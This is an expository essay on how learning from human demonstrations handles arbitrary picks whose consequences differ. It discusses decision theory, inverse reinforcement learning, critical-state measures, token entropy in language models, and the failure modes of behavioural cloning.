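# When human demonstrations do not show which choices matter

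## Arbitrary picks and the ways of learning from demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns a task from records of a person, called the demonstrator, doing it, rather than from rules a programmer writes. The approach is attractive because skilled people can usually show what they do much more easily than they can explain what makes it good. One weakness is that the records show which option the demonstrator took but not whether the choice mattered. Competent people often choose arbitrarily between two options because both look equally good at the time, but occasionally the two have very different long-run results.

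When a nurse gives the second dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, rules set the dose and the interval since the first injection, but usually not the arm, so the patient rolls up whichever sleeve is handier. *Contralateral second dose improves antibody responses to a 2-dose mRNA vaccination regimen* notes that vaccinators typically ignore where the earlier dose went, and reports antibody measurements from 947 adults which suggest that the site may matter. People who had the second dose in the opposite arm had more antibody against the virus's spike protein than people who had both doses in the same arm, and the difference grew from 1.1-fold to 1.4-fold by 14 months. Among 54 pairs matched for age, sex and timing, the two groups had similar levels at the study's second visit, but by the third and fourth visits the opposite-arm group had levels 1.3-fold to 4-fold higher, depending on the test.

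This evidence alone doesn't justify switching arms. Iro and Buckland (2023), in *Is ipsilateral administration of COVID-19 vaccine boosters the optimal approach?*, discuss a study by Ziegler and colleagues that found the opposite, a stronger response in people who had both doses in the same arm. *A Review of the Effects of Ipsilateral or Contralateral Vaccine Boosting*, from December 2025, describes the human studies as observational and their results as conflicting. Ziegler's team measured antibodies two weeks after the second dose, so differences in timing between studies may explain part of the conflict. To find out which arm is better, if either is, researchers have to draw blood from patients over months, because watching even excellent nurses would not show it.

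### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser named this kind of act in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, quotes their definition that people choose among options when taking one is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". People pick when they have no such differences in preference. Sunstein finds picking throughout ordinary life, in grocery stores and even in the voting booth, and he thinks it has big advantages over choosing because it is easier and simpler.

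If you are offered a candy from a bowl of identical ones, you may prefer taking one to taking none but have no reason to take any particular one. Ullmann-Margalit uses this case in *Opting*, an essay from 1984/85, alongside Leibniz's view that among absolutely indifferent things "there can be no choice", because a choice needs a reason. People take a candy anyway. She adds that picks need not be trivial, which matters a good deal for machine learning. A decision counts as a pick because the person's preferences and reasons are symmetrical among the options, and they can be symmetrical however much depends on the result.

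Picking is also different from tossing a coin. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists picking and randomizing as separate ways of deciding when a person's reasons don't single out an option, alongside deferring and judging. So arbitrary picks, meaning selections between options that the demonstrator has no reason to rank, don't have to come out fifty-fifty over many repetitions. Sometimes the demonstrator takes each option about equally often in the same state, which produces an even split in the record, and sometimes they take the same option every time despite having no reason to prefer it.

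### Where arbitrary picks come from

An arbitrary pick can have at least four causes: the person is truly indifferent, cannot compare the options, does not know their later effects, or follows a habit or convention that somebody chose without a reason. These causes can produce identical records, but a learner should draw different conclusions from each.

The candy bowl is a case of true indifference. The person has looked at both options, understands them, and values them equally. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, notes that an indifferent person might as well take one option, take the other, randomize or delegate. An observer who sees only the behaviour therefore has trouble telling indifference from a real preference. Danan recounts a remedy that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1954, in which a small bonus is added to the option not taken. Any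 bonus, however small, should change an indifferent person's choice, while a small enough bonus won't change the choice of someone with a strict preference.

Danan turns this suggestion into a theorem. He separates what people do from what they like, and assumes that they always take an option they strictly like better. In his example, a shopper always takes the bundle with more goods in total and, when totals tie, the bundle with more of good 1. The shopper might care about both the total and good 1, might be indifferent between all bundles and merely choose in a regular way, or might care only about the total and use good 1 as a tie-breaker. Only the last reading is possible if likings are continuous (an option strictly worse than another stays worse after a small enough change) and every option has a slightly better one close by. An indifferent choice then shows up as a sudden jump in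 behaviour, because an arbitrarily small improvement to the rejected option reverses the choice. The proof also assumes that the person can compare every pair of options, which may not be true.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has the best-known argument that people sometimes can't rank one option as better than, worse than or equal to another. In *Hard Choices*, she asks the reader to taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judge which tastes better right now. Suppose neither does. Whipped cream would improve the pie, but the improved pie may still not taste better than the sorbet. If so, the sorbet and the plain pie were not equally good, because any improvement to the pie would then have made it taste better than the sorbet.

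Chang argues that not knowing which option is better can't fully explain the taster's difficulty, at least for desserts, because people have authority over how things taste to them at the moment. She calls such options "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare, rather than "incomparable". She would probably object to calling the resulting selection an arbitrary pick, since she thinks people can resolve hard choices rationally. For someone reading a behavioural record, the right label matters less than the dessert test, in which a small improvement to one option decides the choice for an indifferent person but leaves the person choosing between sorbet and pie undecided.

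That insensitivity can leave a person worse off. Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) shows that someone who systematically randomizes between noncomparable options can end up in a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses such traps, in which a series of trades, each acceptable by the person's own preferences, leaves them with something worse than what they could have kept for free. For example, suppose you have the pie and cream, and someone offers to swap it for the sorbet. You can't compare them, so you toss a coin. If you end up with the sorbet, someone offers the plain pie for it, and you toss again because you can't compare those either. One time in four, you finish with the plain pie, which you rank below the pie and cream. If you would pay a little to get the cream back, the cycle can begin again, and your losses add up.

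The trouble does not arise with true indifference. If sorbet and plain pie are equally good to you, then the pie with cream is better than the sorbet, and you turn down the first swap. This fits the other half of Danan's result, that randomizing is worse than deliberately selecting an option when the options are noncomparable, but not when you are indifferent between them. Gustafsson adds that somebody who calls themselves indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and stays indifferent when Boston costs a dollar, has the same insensitivity and is open to a similar pump. So a sensible demonstrator who can't compare the options has a reason to pick one and stay with it. The record may then show a perfectly consistent preference that the person doesn't have.

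The nurse is ignorant of later effects. The options differ in a way that would matter to someone in this situation if they knew about it. Ullmann-Margalit describes something close to this at the scale of a whole life, which she calls drifting. People who drift know that they are making decisions but not that any of the decisions is big. They can see only in retrospect that a run of small steps fixed the course of a career or a marriage. She suspects some drifters of self-deception, but a demonstrator can miss later effects without self-deception, simply because they cannot see far ahead.

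Finally, habit or convention can make an arbitrary choice regular. A nurse may always use the left arm because the chair stands on that side of the room, or because the clinic's first nurse did. Danan gives an example of how taking such regularity at face value can do harm. A planner must decide between two policies. One citizen strictly prefers the first and chooses it when asked. Another is indifferent but happens to choose the second. Adopting the first policy would help one citizen and hurt nobody, but a planner who interprets both choices as preferences will see a conflict of interests and may block the improvement.

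### How machines learn from people

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer preferences from sequences of actions. Both describe the world as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some *state*, and the person takes an *action*. The action brings a *reward*, a number for how good the immediate result is. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

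Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so a reward of 2 that arrives five steps from now is worth γ⁵ × 2 today. The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected total of discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then continuing by a given policy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

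Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the value of the next state accounts for all later rewards. The value gap is the difference between the true action values of two options, and a choice matters when this gap is large.

If engineers know the reward function, they can use reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its policy by trial and error. The function is easy to write for chess, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust, citing 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, note that it is hard to write for scrambling an egg. For such tasks, engineers can use demonstrations instead, and they have several methods for doing so.

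*Behavioural cloning* is the most direct way to learn from demonstrations. It is ordinary supervised learning, in which the system learns from many state-action pairs to predict the action from the state. It requires no assumption that the demonstrator acted well or had any purpose.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to recover the purpose of the observed behaviour by searching for a reward function that explains it. Engineers can then train a policy on that reward, including for situations that the demonstrations never covered. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. It improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

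IRL needs some assumption linking values to actions, and the obvious one, that people always take the best action, fits real records badly. In theory one action almost always has the highest value, so a perfect decision-maker would take it every time. Real people vary. Economists usually explain the variation by supposing that the person sees something the observer doesn't, some passing factor that tips each decision. With the usual mathematical form for those hidden factors, the result is the *softmax choice model*, also called Boltzmann rationality:

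P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/T)

The sum runs over all available actions b. T is the temperature, which sets how noisy the behaviour is. When T is near zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and when T is very high, all actions are nearly equally likely. With two options, the probabilities depend only on T and the gap between the options' values. At T = 1, a gap of 0 gives an even split, and a gap of 2 gives the better option a probability of 88%.

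In *preference comparison*, the person gives judgments instead of actions. The system shows two alternatives, such as two short clips of a robot at work or two written answers, and the person says which is better. The system then fits a reward function that gives the preferred alternatives higher total reward, usually by applying the same softmax formula to each pair.

### The two-branch example

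A small example shows the problem. A demonstrator reaches a fork and goes left or right. Neither branch contains a further choice, and for five steps the two look the same and give no reward. Then the left branch gives a reward of 2 and the right branch gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1.

Left is therefore worth 0.9⁵ × 2 = 1.18 at the fork and right is worth 0, so the value gap is 1.18. These values don't depend on how the demonstrator behaves later, because no decisions remain after the fork.

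The demonstrator ignores anything five or more steps away, which is a crude but exact way to model limited foresight. Neither branch gives any reward within the first four steps, so the demonstrator values both actions at 0. The softmax formula then gives an even split, for example 50 left and 50 right out of 100 trips. A demonstrator with the same temperature who saw the whole branch would go left about 77% of the time.

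In another state of the same environment, one action immediately gives the same prize, worth 2, and the other gives 0. The demonstrator takes the prize there 88% of the time, so this is a competent person who wants it. An engineer checking the quality of the demonstrations would be pleased with that figure and would have no obvious reason to trust the demonstrator less at the fork.

Savage's bonus doesn't help the engineer either. Adding an immediate bonus of 0.1 to the right branch makes the demonstrator choose it slightly more often, about 52% of the time. That is the correct response for someone who is indifferent between the branches as they see them. But even with the bonus, right is still worse than left by 1.08. The test reveals the demonstrator's indifference, which in this case is mistaken.

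### What "no information" means

In this example, the even split at the fork carries no information about which branch is better, but not because the split is even.

Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses: that left pays the 2, or that right does. Bayes' rule tells the learner how to revise its beliefs after seeing a record of picks:

odds after the record = odds before × P(record | left is better) / P(record | right is better)

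The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the picks are equally probable whichever branch is better, the ratio is 1 and the picks carry no information about which one is. A learner who knows how the picks came about should then keep the belief it started with, whether that was 50% for left or, on other grounds, 90%.

The short-sighted demonstrator meets this condition. The prize lies beyond what they consider, so moving it from one branch to the other would not change their behaviour. Under both hypotheses, each pick has probability one half and any particular sequence of 100 picks has probability 0.5¹⁰⁰. The likelihood ratio would therefore be 1 even if chance produced 60 lefts. The probabilities are also the same under a third hypothesis, that the branches are equally good, so the even split is no evidence for equality.

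At the state with the immediate prize, by contrast, a learner who didn't know which action gave the prize of 2 would get a likelihood ratio of 0.88 to 0.12, or about 7.4, in favor of the action taken from seeing the demonstrator choose once. Nine picks of one action and one of the other would give a combined ratio of nearly nine million to one.

A fixed habit can also satisfy the definition. If the nurse uses the left arm because of where the chair stands, the probability of "left" is close to 1 whichever arm is better, so the ratio stays at 1 even after a thousand left-arm injections. Conventions are less clear-cut. Some may have survived because people who did the opposite got worse results and gave up. Such conventions do carry information, even though no one who follows them today could say why.

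The definition excludes true indifference in someone who foresees everything that follows. If one branch had been better by 1.18, that person would have chosen it more often, so their even split is evidence against a large gap. A learner should therefore treat the same 50 lefts and 50 rights in opposite ways depending on how far ahead the demonstrator could see. If it wrongly assumes that the short-sighted demonstrator had full foresight, it will conclude that the two branches are equally good.

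## Measuring how much a choice matters

The value gap compares two options, but a chess player may have thirty moves and a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways. Researchers have therefore proposed several measures that reduce the action values in a state to a single number. A state with a high number is *critical*, meaning the action taken there strongly affects the final result.

### Comparing action values

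Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people judge when to trust a robot. In one of their examples, a self-driving car on an empty highway can speed up or drift slightly without consequence, but it must slow down at once if the car in front brakes hard. They call a state critical if acting randomly there would turn out much worse than acting optimally:

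max Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over all actions > t

The engineer sets the threshold t. At the fork in the two-branch example, the best action is worth 1.18 and the average is 0.59, so the state scores 1.18 − 0.59 = 0.59. The state with the immediate prize scores 2 − 1 = 1.

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, use the variance of the action values instead:

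importance(s) = average over all actions of (Q(s, a) − average Q)²

They reason that a choice matters if making it removes much of the uncertainty about the outcome. To measure this, they take the variance of the total reward before the choice and subtract the average variance that remains after it. The difference equals the variance of the action values, which is 0.35 at the fork and 1 at the prize state.

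They tested the measure in a maze of 121 cells, where a column of cliffs had a single gap. The gap got the highest score. One learning system nearly always took the best action it knew in the top-scoring tenth of states and explored more freely elsewhere. It needed a median of 6,450 steps to learn the shortest path, compared with 22,815 for a standard system.

With two options, best minus average and variance always rank states in the same order, because the first is half the gap between the two values and the second is the square of that half. With more options they can disagree. Suppose one action out of ten is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Best minus average is then 0.9. If nine are worth 1 and one is worth 0, best minus average is only 0.1. The variance is 0.09 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a state where only one action works from a state where only one action fails.

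The variance may also be low when one action is disastrous but most others are harmless. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) gives the example of a driver on a straight, empty road, where a sudden turn of the wheel would put the car into a wall but most other actions make no difference. Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the driver takes it, which they think may be closer to what people mean by a critical state. But a good driver never turns into the wall, so the fatal action gets a weight of zero and the score falls further. The weighted score therefore depends on how likely the driver is to choose badly as well as on how much the choice matters.

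A bigger problem for learning from demonstrations is where to get the action values. The scores of 0.59 and 0.35 use the true values. The short-sighted demonstrator valued both branches at 0, and with those values the fork scores 0 on both measures. Huang and colleagues and Karino and colleagues avoided this problem because their systems learned action values by trial and error with a known reward, which an engineer who has only recordings can't do.

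### SCRIM and small errors

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, developed a measure specifically for behavioural cloning, which normally gives every recorded state equal weight. SCRIM, short for State CRIticality Measure, is the most harm that a small error around the demonstrated action could do:

C(s) = max F(s, a* + δ) − F(s, a*), where no component of δ exceeds ε

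Here a* is the demonstrator's action, δ is a disturbance and ε is the largest disturbance allowed. F is a learned value that is higher when the robot is more likely to fail.

The researchers clone a policy from the demonstrations and freeze it. They then train a second network, the adversary, which adds a small disturbance to every action of the frozen policy. The adversary's reward is −1 if the robot succeeds and 0 otherwise, so training pushes it towards disturbances that make the robot fail. A third network, the critic, learns to predict that reward from the state and the disturbed action, and this prediction is F. Finally, for each recorded state, the researchers add the adversary's disturbance to the demonstrator's action and compute how much F rises.

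In a task where a simulated robot picks up a hammer, the score peaks while the gripper is lining up with the handle. The gripper hasn't touched the hammer yet, but a small misalignment at this point can make the hammer fall out of the grip later. The two older measures missed this phase and peaked during contact.

Ciftci and colleagues then trained new policies, giving more weight to high-scoring states. The table shows the percentage of successful runs out of 100 for each weighting method.

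| Task | Equal weights | Best minus average | Variance | SCRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 68 | 74 | 77 | 91 |
| Turning a faucet | 39 | 33 | 44.6 | 47 |
| Inserting a peg | 26 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Hammering a nail | 61 | 67 | 65 | 83 |
| Average | 48.5 | 46.0 | 49.2 | 61.5 |

The gains on cubes and hammering are too large to be luck, but the gain on the faucet could be, because each figure comes from only 100 runs. There was no gain on the peg, which the researchers attribute to the cloned policy already being accurate at that task's critical states, so extra weight had little to correct. The older measures may also have done poorly more because of estimation errors than because of how they are defined. Both need accurate values for every possible action, while SCRIM needs them only near the policy's actions.

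On a real robot arm, success rose from 14 of 25 trials to 19 of 25 (56% to 76%) at stacking cubes, and from 14 of 25 to 22 of 25 (56% to 88%) at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. The improvement at stacking could easily be chance, but the improvement at hanging tape is harder to explain that way.

A more direct check of the score was to disturb the robot only at selected moments. In simulated cube stacking, success fell by 13 points when the adversary acted on the highest-scoring 5% of steps, and by 6 points when it acted on a random 5%. In hammering, with 10% of steps, success fell by 20 points at the highest-scoring steps and 1 point at random ones. Random noise of the same size at the high-scoring steps lowered success by at most 3 points on any task. A high score therefore marks a moment when particular small errors are dangerous, though most small errors may still be harmless.

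One limit of SCRIM for arbitrary picks is that it needs trial runs and a signal of success or failure. The real robot needed 50 runs for the cubes and 150 for the tape, while the simulated tasks took between 100,000 and a million steps. Many of these runs fail on purpose, which is acceptable when a robot is handling cubes but not when it is treating patients. Ciftci and colleagues also computed scores in a simulated reconstruction of the cube task, and reweighting by those scores raised success there from 40% to 66%. They have not yet checked whether the improvement carries over to the physical robot.

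SCRIM is also limited to testing small errors, so it can miss a fork between two distinct options. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-branch example steers with a wheel that runs from −1 to 1, and any negative setting leads left. They steer at −0.8 on some trips and 0.8 on others, and ε is 0.2. No allowed disturbance moves them onto the other branch, so the fork scores 0 whichever way they went, although the value gap is 1.18.

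Raising ε until a disturbance could cross from one branch to the other would make every state look critical, so the measure would no longer distinguish between them. In the cube task, random disturbances of up to 0.005 at every step cut the cloned policy's success from 72% to 24%, and disturbances of up to 0.02 cut it to zero.

The theorem behind SCRIM has the same limitation. It bounds the reward a cloned policy loses in terms of its errors, with each error weighted by the state's score, but it assumes that no small change to the demonstrated action would improve the result. Steering right at the fork satisfies this assumption even though it is the wrong way to go. This is not a problem when SCRIM is used to find where precision matters, but an engineer who used it to look for arbitrary choices with large consequences would wrongly conclude that there were none.

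### Reading importance off variability

One shortcut that needs no trial runs is to guess that a choice matters if a skilled person makes it the same way every time, and that it doesn't if they vary it.

Huang and colleagues give a formal version of this as a second definition of a critical state. A state is critical if the policy's *entropy* there, a measure of how spread out its choices are, is below a threshold:

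H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) × log π(a | s) < t

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. With natural logarithms, the 88–12 split at the prize state has an entropy of 0.37. The even split at the fork has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two actions. By this rule, the fork matters as little as a choice between two identical branches.

The rule makes sense for the policies they studied because the training method rewards random behaviour as well as success. A policy trained this way learns to act consistently only where its learned values favour particular actions. Low entropy therefore shows what the policy treats as important, including its mistakes, which a prospective user needs to see. One example is a car whose policy treats stopping at an empty crosswalk as critical.

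They tested the idea on 60 people with two driving policies that crashed about equally often, although one failed in some simple traffic situations. People who had seen each policy's critical states said they would take control from the worse one significantly more often. People who had watched a minute of driving, or had seen randomly chosen states, did not. (For this study the researchers picked the critical states by learned action values, which they had found more reliable than entropy.)

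Todorov and Jordan (2002) make the argument for human movement in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*. People reach their goals reliably, but their movements rarely repeat in detail. Todorov and Jordan explain this by arguing that the best strategy under uncertainty corrects only deviations that interfere with the goal.

Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, give the mathematics. Corrections take effort, and stronger muscle commands are noisier, so there is nothing to gain from correcting a harmless deviation. They define harmless by the *optimal cost-to-go* v(x), which is the expected cost from state x onwards if the person continues in the best possible way. A deviation Δx from the average movement is redundant if

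v(x + Δx) − v(x) = 0

The controller does not correct such deviations, so they accumulate as visible variation. In one of their simulations, two points have to stop at the same place, which the controller chooses. The points always finish close together, but where they meet varies a lot from trial to trial. In another, a point has to pass through two targets on its way to a third, and its path varies least at the targets.

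Robot programmers turned this pattern around and used variation to infer what the task requires. Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2007), in *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, taught a small humanoid robot by moving its arms through a task four to seven times. In a chess task, the hand approached the queen along many different paths but gripped and pushed it in much the same way each time. The robot's later attempts were scored by

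cost = (x − x̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̂)

where x is the robot's position, x̂ is the typical position at that moment and Σ is the covariance across demonstrations, which describes how much they varied and in which directions. Because the formula uses the inverse of Σ, errors are expensive where the demonstrator was consistent. If the hand's position varied by 10 mm during the approach and 1 mm at the grip, the same error costs a hundred times as much at the grip.

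The idea was still in use in 2019, when Jaquier, Ginsbourger and Calinon described, in *Learning from demonstration with model-based Gaussian process*, a robot that follows required points precisely and, where the demonstrations varied widely, gives way when pushed.

### When the demonstrator does not know

Inferring that a choice is unimportant because it varies depends on an assumption in Todorov and Jordan's definition. The cost-to-go covers everything that follows, so the person has to know, at least implicitly, how much each deviation will add to it. That is plausible for a reaching movement that someone has made thousands of times and whose result appears within a second, but it is false at the fork.

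If left counts as −1 and right as 1, the even split at the fork has a variance of 1, and the choices at the prize state have a variance of 0.42. A robot that weights its errors in copying the demonstrator by the inverse of the variance would therefore weight errors at the prize state 2.4 times as heavily as errors at the fork. The fork would get the lowest weight possible for a two-way choice.

Experiments provide evidence that people's corrections depend on what they know. In *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2017) had 16 people put a finger on the balance point of a dumbbell drawn on a screen. The point is harder to find when the dumbbell's two discs differ in size. The researchers hid the cursor during the reach and, on some trials, secretly shifted it sideways before it reappeared. People then had three seconds to adjust. They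 fully corrected the shift when the discs were equal but only partly when they were unequal, although the same scoring rule applied to both.

The participants behaved sensibly. Moving closer to your best guess gains you less when you are unsure where the target is, and they corrected just enough to avoid a significant drop in their scores. But someone who inferred from the leftover error how much accuracy mattered would conclude that it mattered less with unequal discs. The participants at least knew they were unsure, whereas the demonstrator at the fork is unaware of being unsure and so has no reason to make any correction.

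Inferring importance from consistency can also mislead. Osu, Morishige and colleagues (2015), in *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory*, asked people to make reaching movements through several targets until they had 50 successes. Early on, the paths varied more between targets than at them, as the minimal intervention principle predicts. This difference shrank with practice, significantly in five of six tasks, because people became more consistent between the targets, where the task didn't require a particular path. The researchers think that practised people settle on a standard path and follow it. They also note that the principle could still hold if practice makes people care more about something else, such as effort. Either way, practice alone may make an expert's movements consistent, and engineers usually want experts as demonstrators.

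The nurse who always uses the left arm because of where the chair stands shows zero variance in that choice, so the inverse-variance rule would treat it as infinitely important. Calinon and colleagues note that an expert teacher deliberately explores the variation that a task allows, while a naive user may repeat the task the same way every time. So their method works best when the teacher already knows what doesn't matter and takes care to show it.

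### Uncertain words in language models

In text written by language models, high variation often means the opposite. These models write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The entropy of that distribution can be computed at every position.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. Over half had an entropy below 0.01, so the next token was practically certain. Only 20% were above 0.672, close to the 0.69 of a fair coin toss. The most certain tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The most uncertain included "however", "since" and "suppose", which often begin a new step in the reasoning. The researchers call these forking tokens.

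They then trained models by reinforcement learning, using a program that checks the final answers. One version learned from every token and another only from the 20% with the highest entropy. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 70.7% on six mathematics tests when it learned only from the high-entropy tokens, against 66.6% when it learned from all of them. The gain was 3 points for a model with 14 billion parameters and half a point for one with 8 billion. Learning only from the other 80% of tokens made results much worse.

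This is good evidence that the useful learning happens at uncertain tokens as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular token decides the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from exploration, since a model that stays uncertain at these points tries more lines of reasoning.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from Microsoft, describes a way to measure the effect of single tokens. The model finishes a partial solution many times from just before a token, and many times from just after it. If the share of correct answers changes sharply between the two, the token is *pivotal*. To save work, the search begins with long stretches of text and keeps splitting only those across which this share changes. The method needs problems whose answers a program can check.

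In the report's main illustration, GPT-4o starts a problem with a 31% chance of success. The word "negative", with a probability of 0.31, makes success likely, and a later token with a probability of 0.12 makes it less likely again. Many other tokens in the solution are far less probable than "negative" but make little difference.

The later token also shows why entropy should not be treated as a measure of importance. Uncertain tokens are often important, but this one mattered even though the model was fairly certain. The model gave its preferred alternative a probability of 0.88, and the resulting 88–12 split has an entropy of about 0.37, the same as at the prize state and well below the 0.672 cutoff for forking tokens. The token still changed the chance of success by at least 20 percentage points.

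The report adds that pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one example, the model can clear fractions from an equation by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are valid, and a mathematician might well choose between them arbitrarily, but the model is more likely to reach the right answer if it cross-multiplies. The value of an action always depends on who continues from there, so a choice that makes no difference for a demonstrator can still matter for the system that learns from them.

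Variation alone therefore shows how strongly the demonstrator, or the model, favours one option over the others. It doesn't show how much depends on the choice unless the engineer also knows how far ahead the demonstrator could see. Unlike a consistent habit, though, an even split leaves about 50 recorded trips down each branch. If the records also include how those trips ended, the engineer can compare the branches directly.

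## What direct imitation does with an arbitrary pick

Behavioural cloning does not use the outcomes of the recorded trips. When those trips are split evenly between options, the policy it learns depends on how training scores the policy's predictions.

### Copying the frequencies

When the actions form a short list, such as left and right, engineers usually train with the *log loss*. Each recorded action adds −log π(a | s) to the loss, which rewards the policy for giving a high probability to what the demonstrator did. If p is the clone's probability of going left, 50 lefts and 50 rights give a total loss of

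−50 log p − 50 log(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 0.5, so the clone goes left half the time and earns 0.59 on average, the same as the demonstrator. Always going left would earn 1.18.

More recordings don't help, because they only bring the clone's frequencies closer to the demonstrator's. Pooling several demonstrators doesn't help much either. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that reproduces the mixed frequencies of several equally represented experts never has a higher expected reward than the best of them, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.

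The problem does not show up in the training loss, which levels off at 0.69 per trip at the fork and would level off at the same value if both branches had a reward of 2.

### Averaging the actions

Steering angles and arm positions vary continuously, so engineers often use squared error instead. The policy outputs a single action, and the loss is the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. The output with the lowest average loss is the mean of the recorded actions.

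Suppose a tree stands in the road, and drivers steer around it at −0.8 on half the trips and 0.8 on the other half. A clone that always steers at 0.8 has a squared error of 0 on half the trips and 1.6² = 2.56 on the rest, an average of 1.28. A clone that always steers at 0 has a squared error of 0.64 on every trip. Training to minimize this error therefore produces a clone that steers at 0 and hits the tree, although every driver avoided it.

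Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, using four simulated navigation tasks with obstacles and 2, 4 or 16 valid routes. The regression policy, which was trained on squared error, followed the invalid average route in all four tasks and never succeeded. It also scored 0% on a real surgical robot that had to grasp tissue in one of two demonstrated ways.

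*Generative policies* avoid the averaging by taking a random number as an extra input. A policy might steer left when the number is negative and right when it is positive, so each action resembles one somebody demonstrated. Two popular kinds, diffusion and flow policies, start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps.

However, the conversion from random number to action is normally continuous, so as the number rises from negative to positive, the steering has to pass through 0. The policy must either switch very sharply or send some trips into the tree. Datres and colleagues prove that the smoother the conversion is, the fewer widely separated options the policy can take with any appreciable probability. In their tests, a flow policy succeeded 100% of the time with 2 routes and 99% with 4, but only 47% and 41% in the two tasks with 16, although it had learned nearly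 all the routes.

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested whether generative policies do well in robotics because people demonstrate tasks in several ways, as many engineers believed. They compared generative and non-generative policies with the same network designs on 28 common benchmarks. The generative policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that need high precision, such as inserting a part.

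They also checked whether the generative policies had learned separate options. In one benchmark, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and when it is at the block's axis of symmetry, it can go round either side equally well. The policy always went round the same side. Replacing its random action with the average of 64 random actions lowered success only from 97% to 95%. On the hardest of the three tasks they checked this way, success fell from 80% to 76%. If the policies had learned clearly separate options, averaging should have lowered success far more.

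In another check, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a policy that never varies. The generative policy still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, so variety in the data can't be the whole explanation. But the gap had been 78% to 58% on the human data, so it shrank by more than half. They call this a slight narrowing, which seems to understate it. They trace the rest of the advantage to refining the action in several steps, with noise added during training. A simple two-step policy with this feature matched the flow policies without learning a distribution of actions.

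Datres and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the data. They estimated how many distinct options the demonstrators took in nearly identical states. The estimates averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 for the standard simulated benchmarks. The estimate for the tissue task was about 2.3, measured over a longer stretch of movement. So averaging fails badly when demonstrators split evenly between options, but popular benchmarks contain very few such splits.

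The demonstrators may still have made many arbitrary picks. Pan and colleagues point out that a robot's observations have so many dimensions that two recordings rarely show conflicting actions in almost the same state. In a kitchen benchmark, people did the subtasks in different orders, and even the regression policy reproduced a similar variety of orders. It had apparently learned to switch between them in response to small differences in what it observed, even if the demonstrators had picked their orders arbitrarily.

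### Tying a pick to an incidental cue

Such a rule can depend on something irrelevant. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, but on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until somebody brakes. If the dashboard is hidden, the clone has to learn from the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

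They produced the same effect in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen. The clone that saw it predicted new demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving study in which a clone that saw the car's past positions predicted the driver better than one that did not, but covered only 54% as much distance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a low loss on held-out recordings does not guarantee success at the task.

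Braking has a real cause that a clone could find, but an arbitrary pick may have none, so any cue that happens to fit the record will lower the loss. Suppose the 100 recordings of the fork also contain 20 irrelevant yes-or-no facts, such as whether the sun was shining. By chance, the best-fitting fact will typically predict about 61 of the 100 picks. If that fact is whether the sun was shining, a clone that copies the pattern will go one way 61% of the time when the sun is out and the other way 61% of the time when it isn't. In a place where the sun always shines, the clone will earn either 0.72 or 0.46 on average, depending on which way it learned to favor in sunshine.

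Held-out recordings would expose a pure coincidence like this one, but not a cue tied to the demonstrator's habit, such as the nurse's chair. A robot trained in that clinic could learn to inject whichever arm is nearer the chair and then switch arms when somebody moves it.

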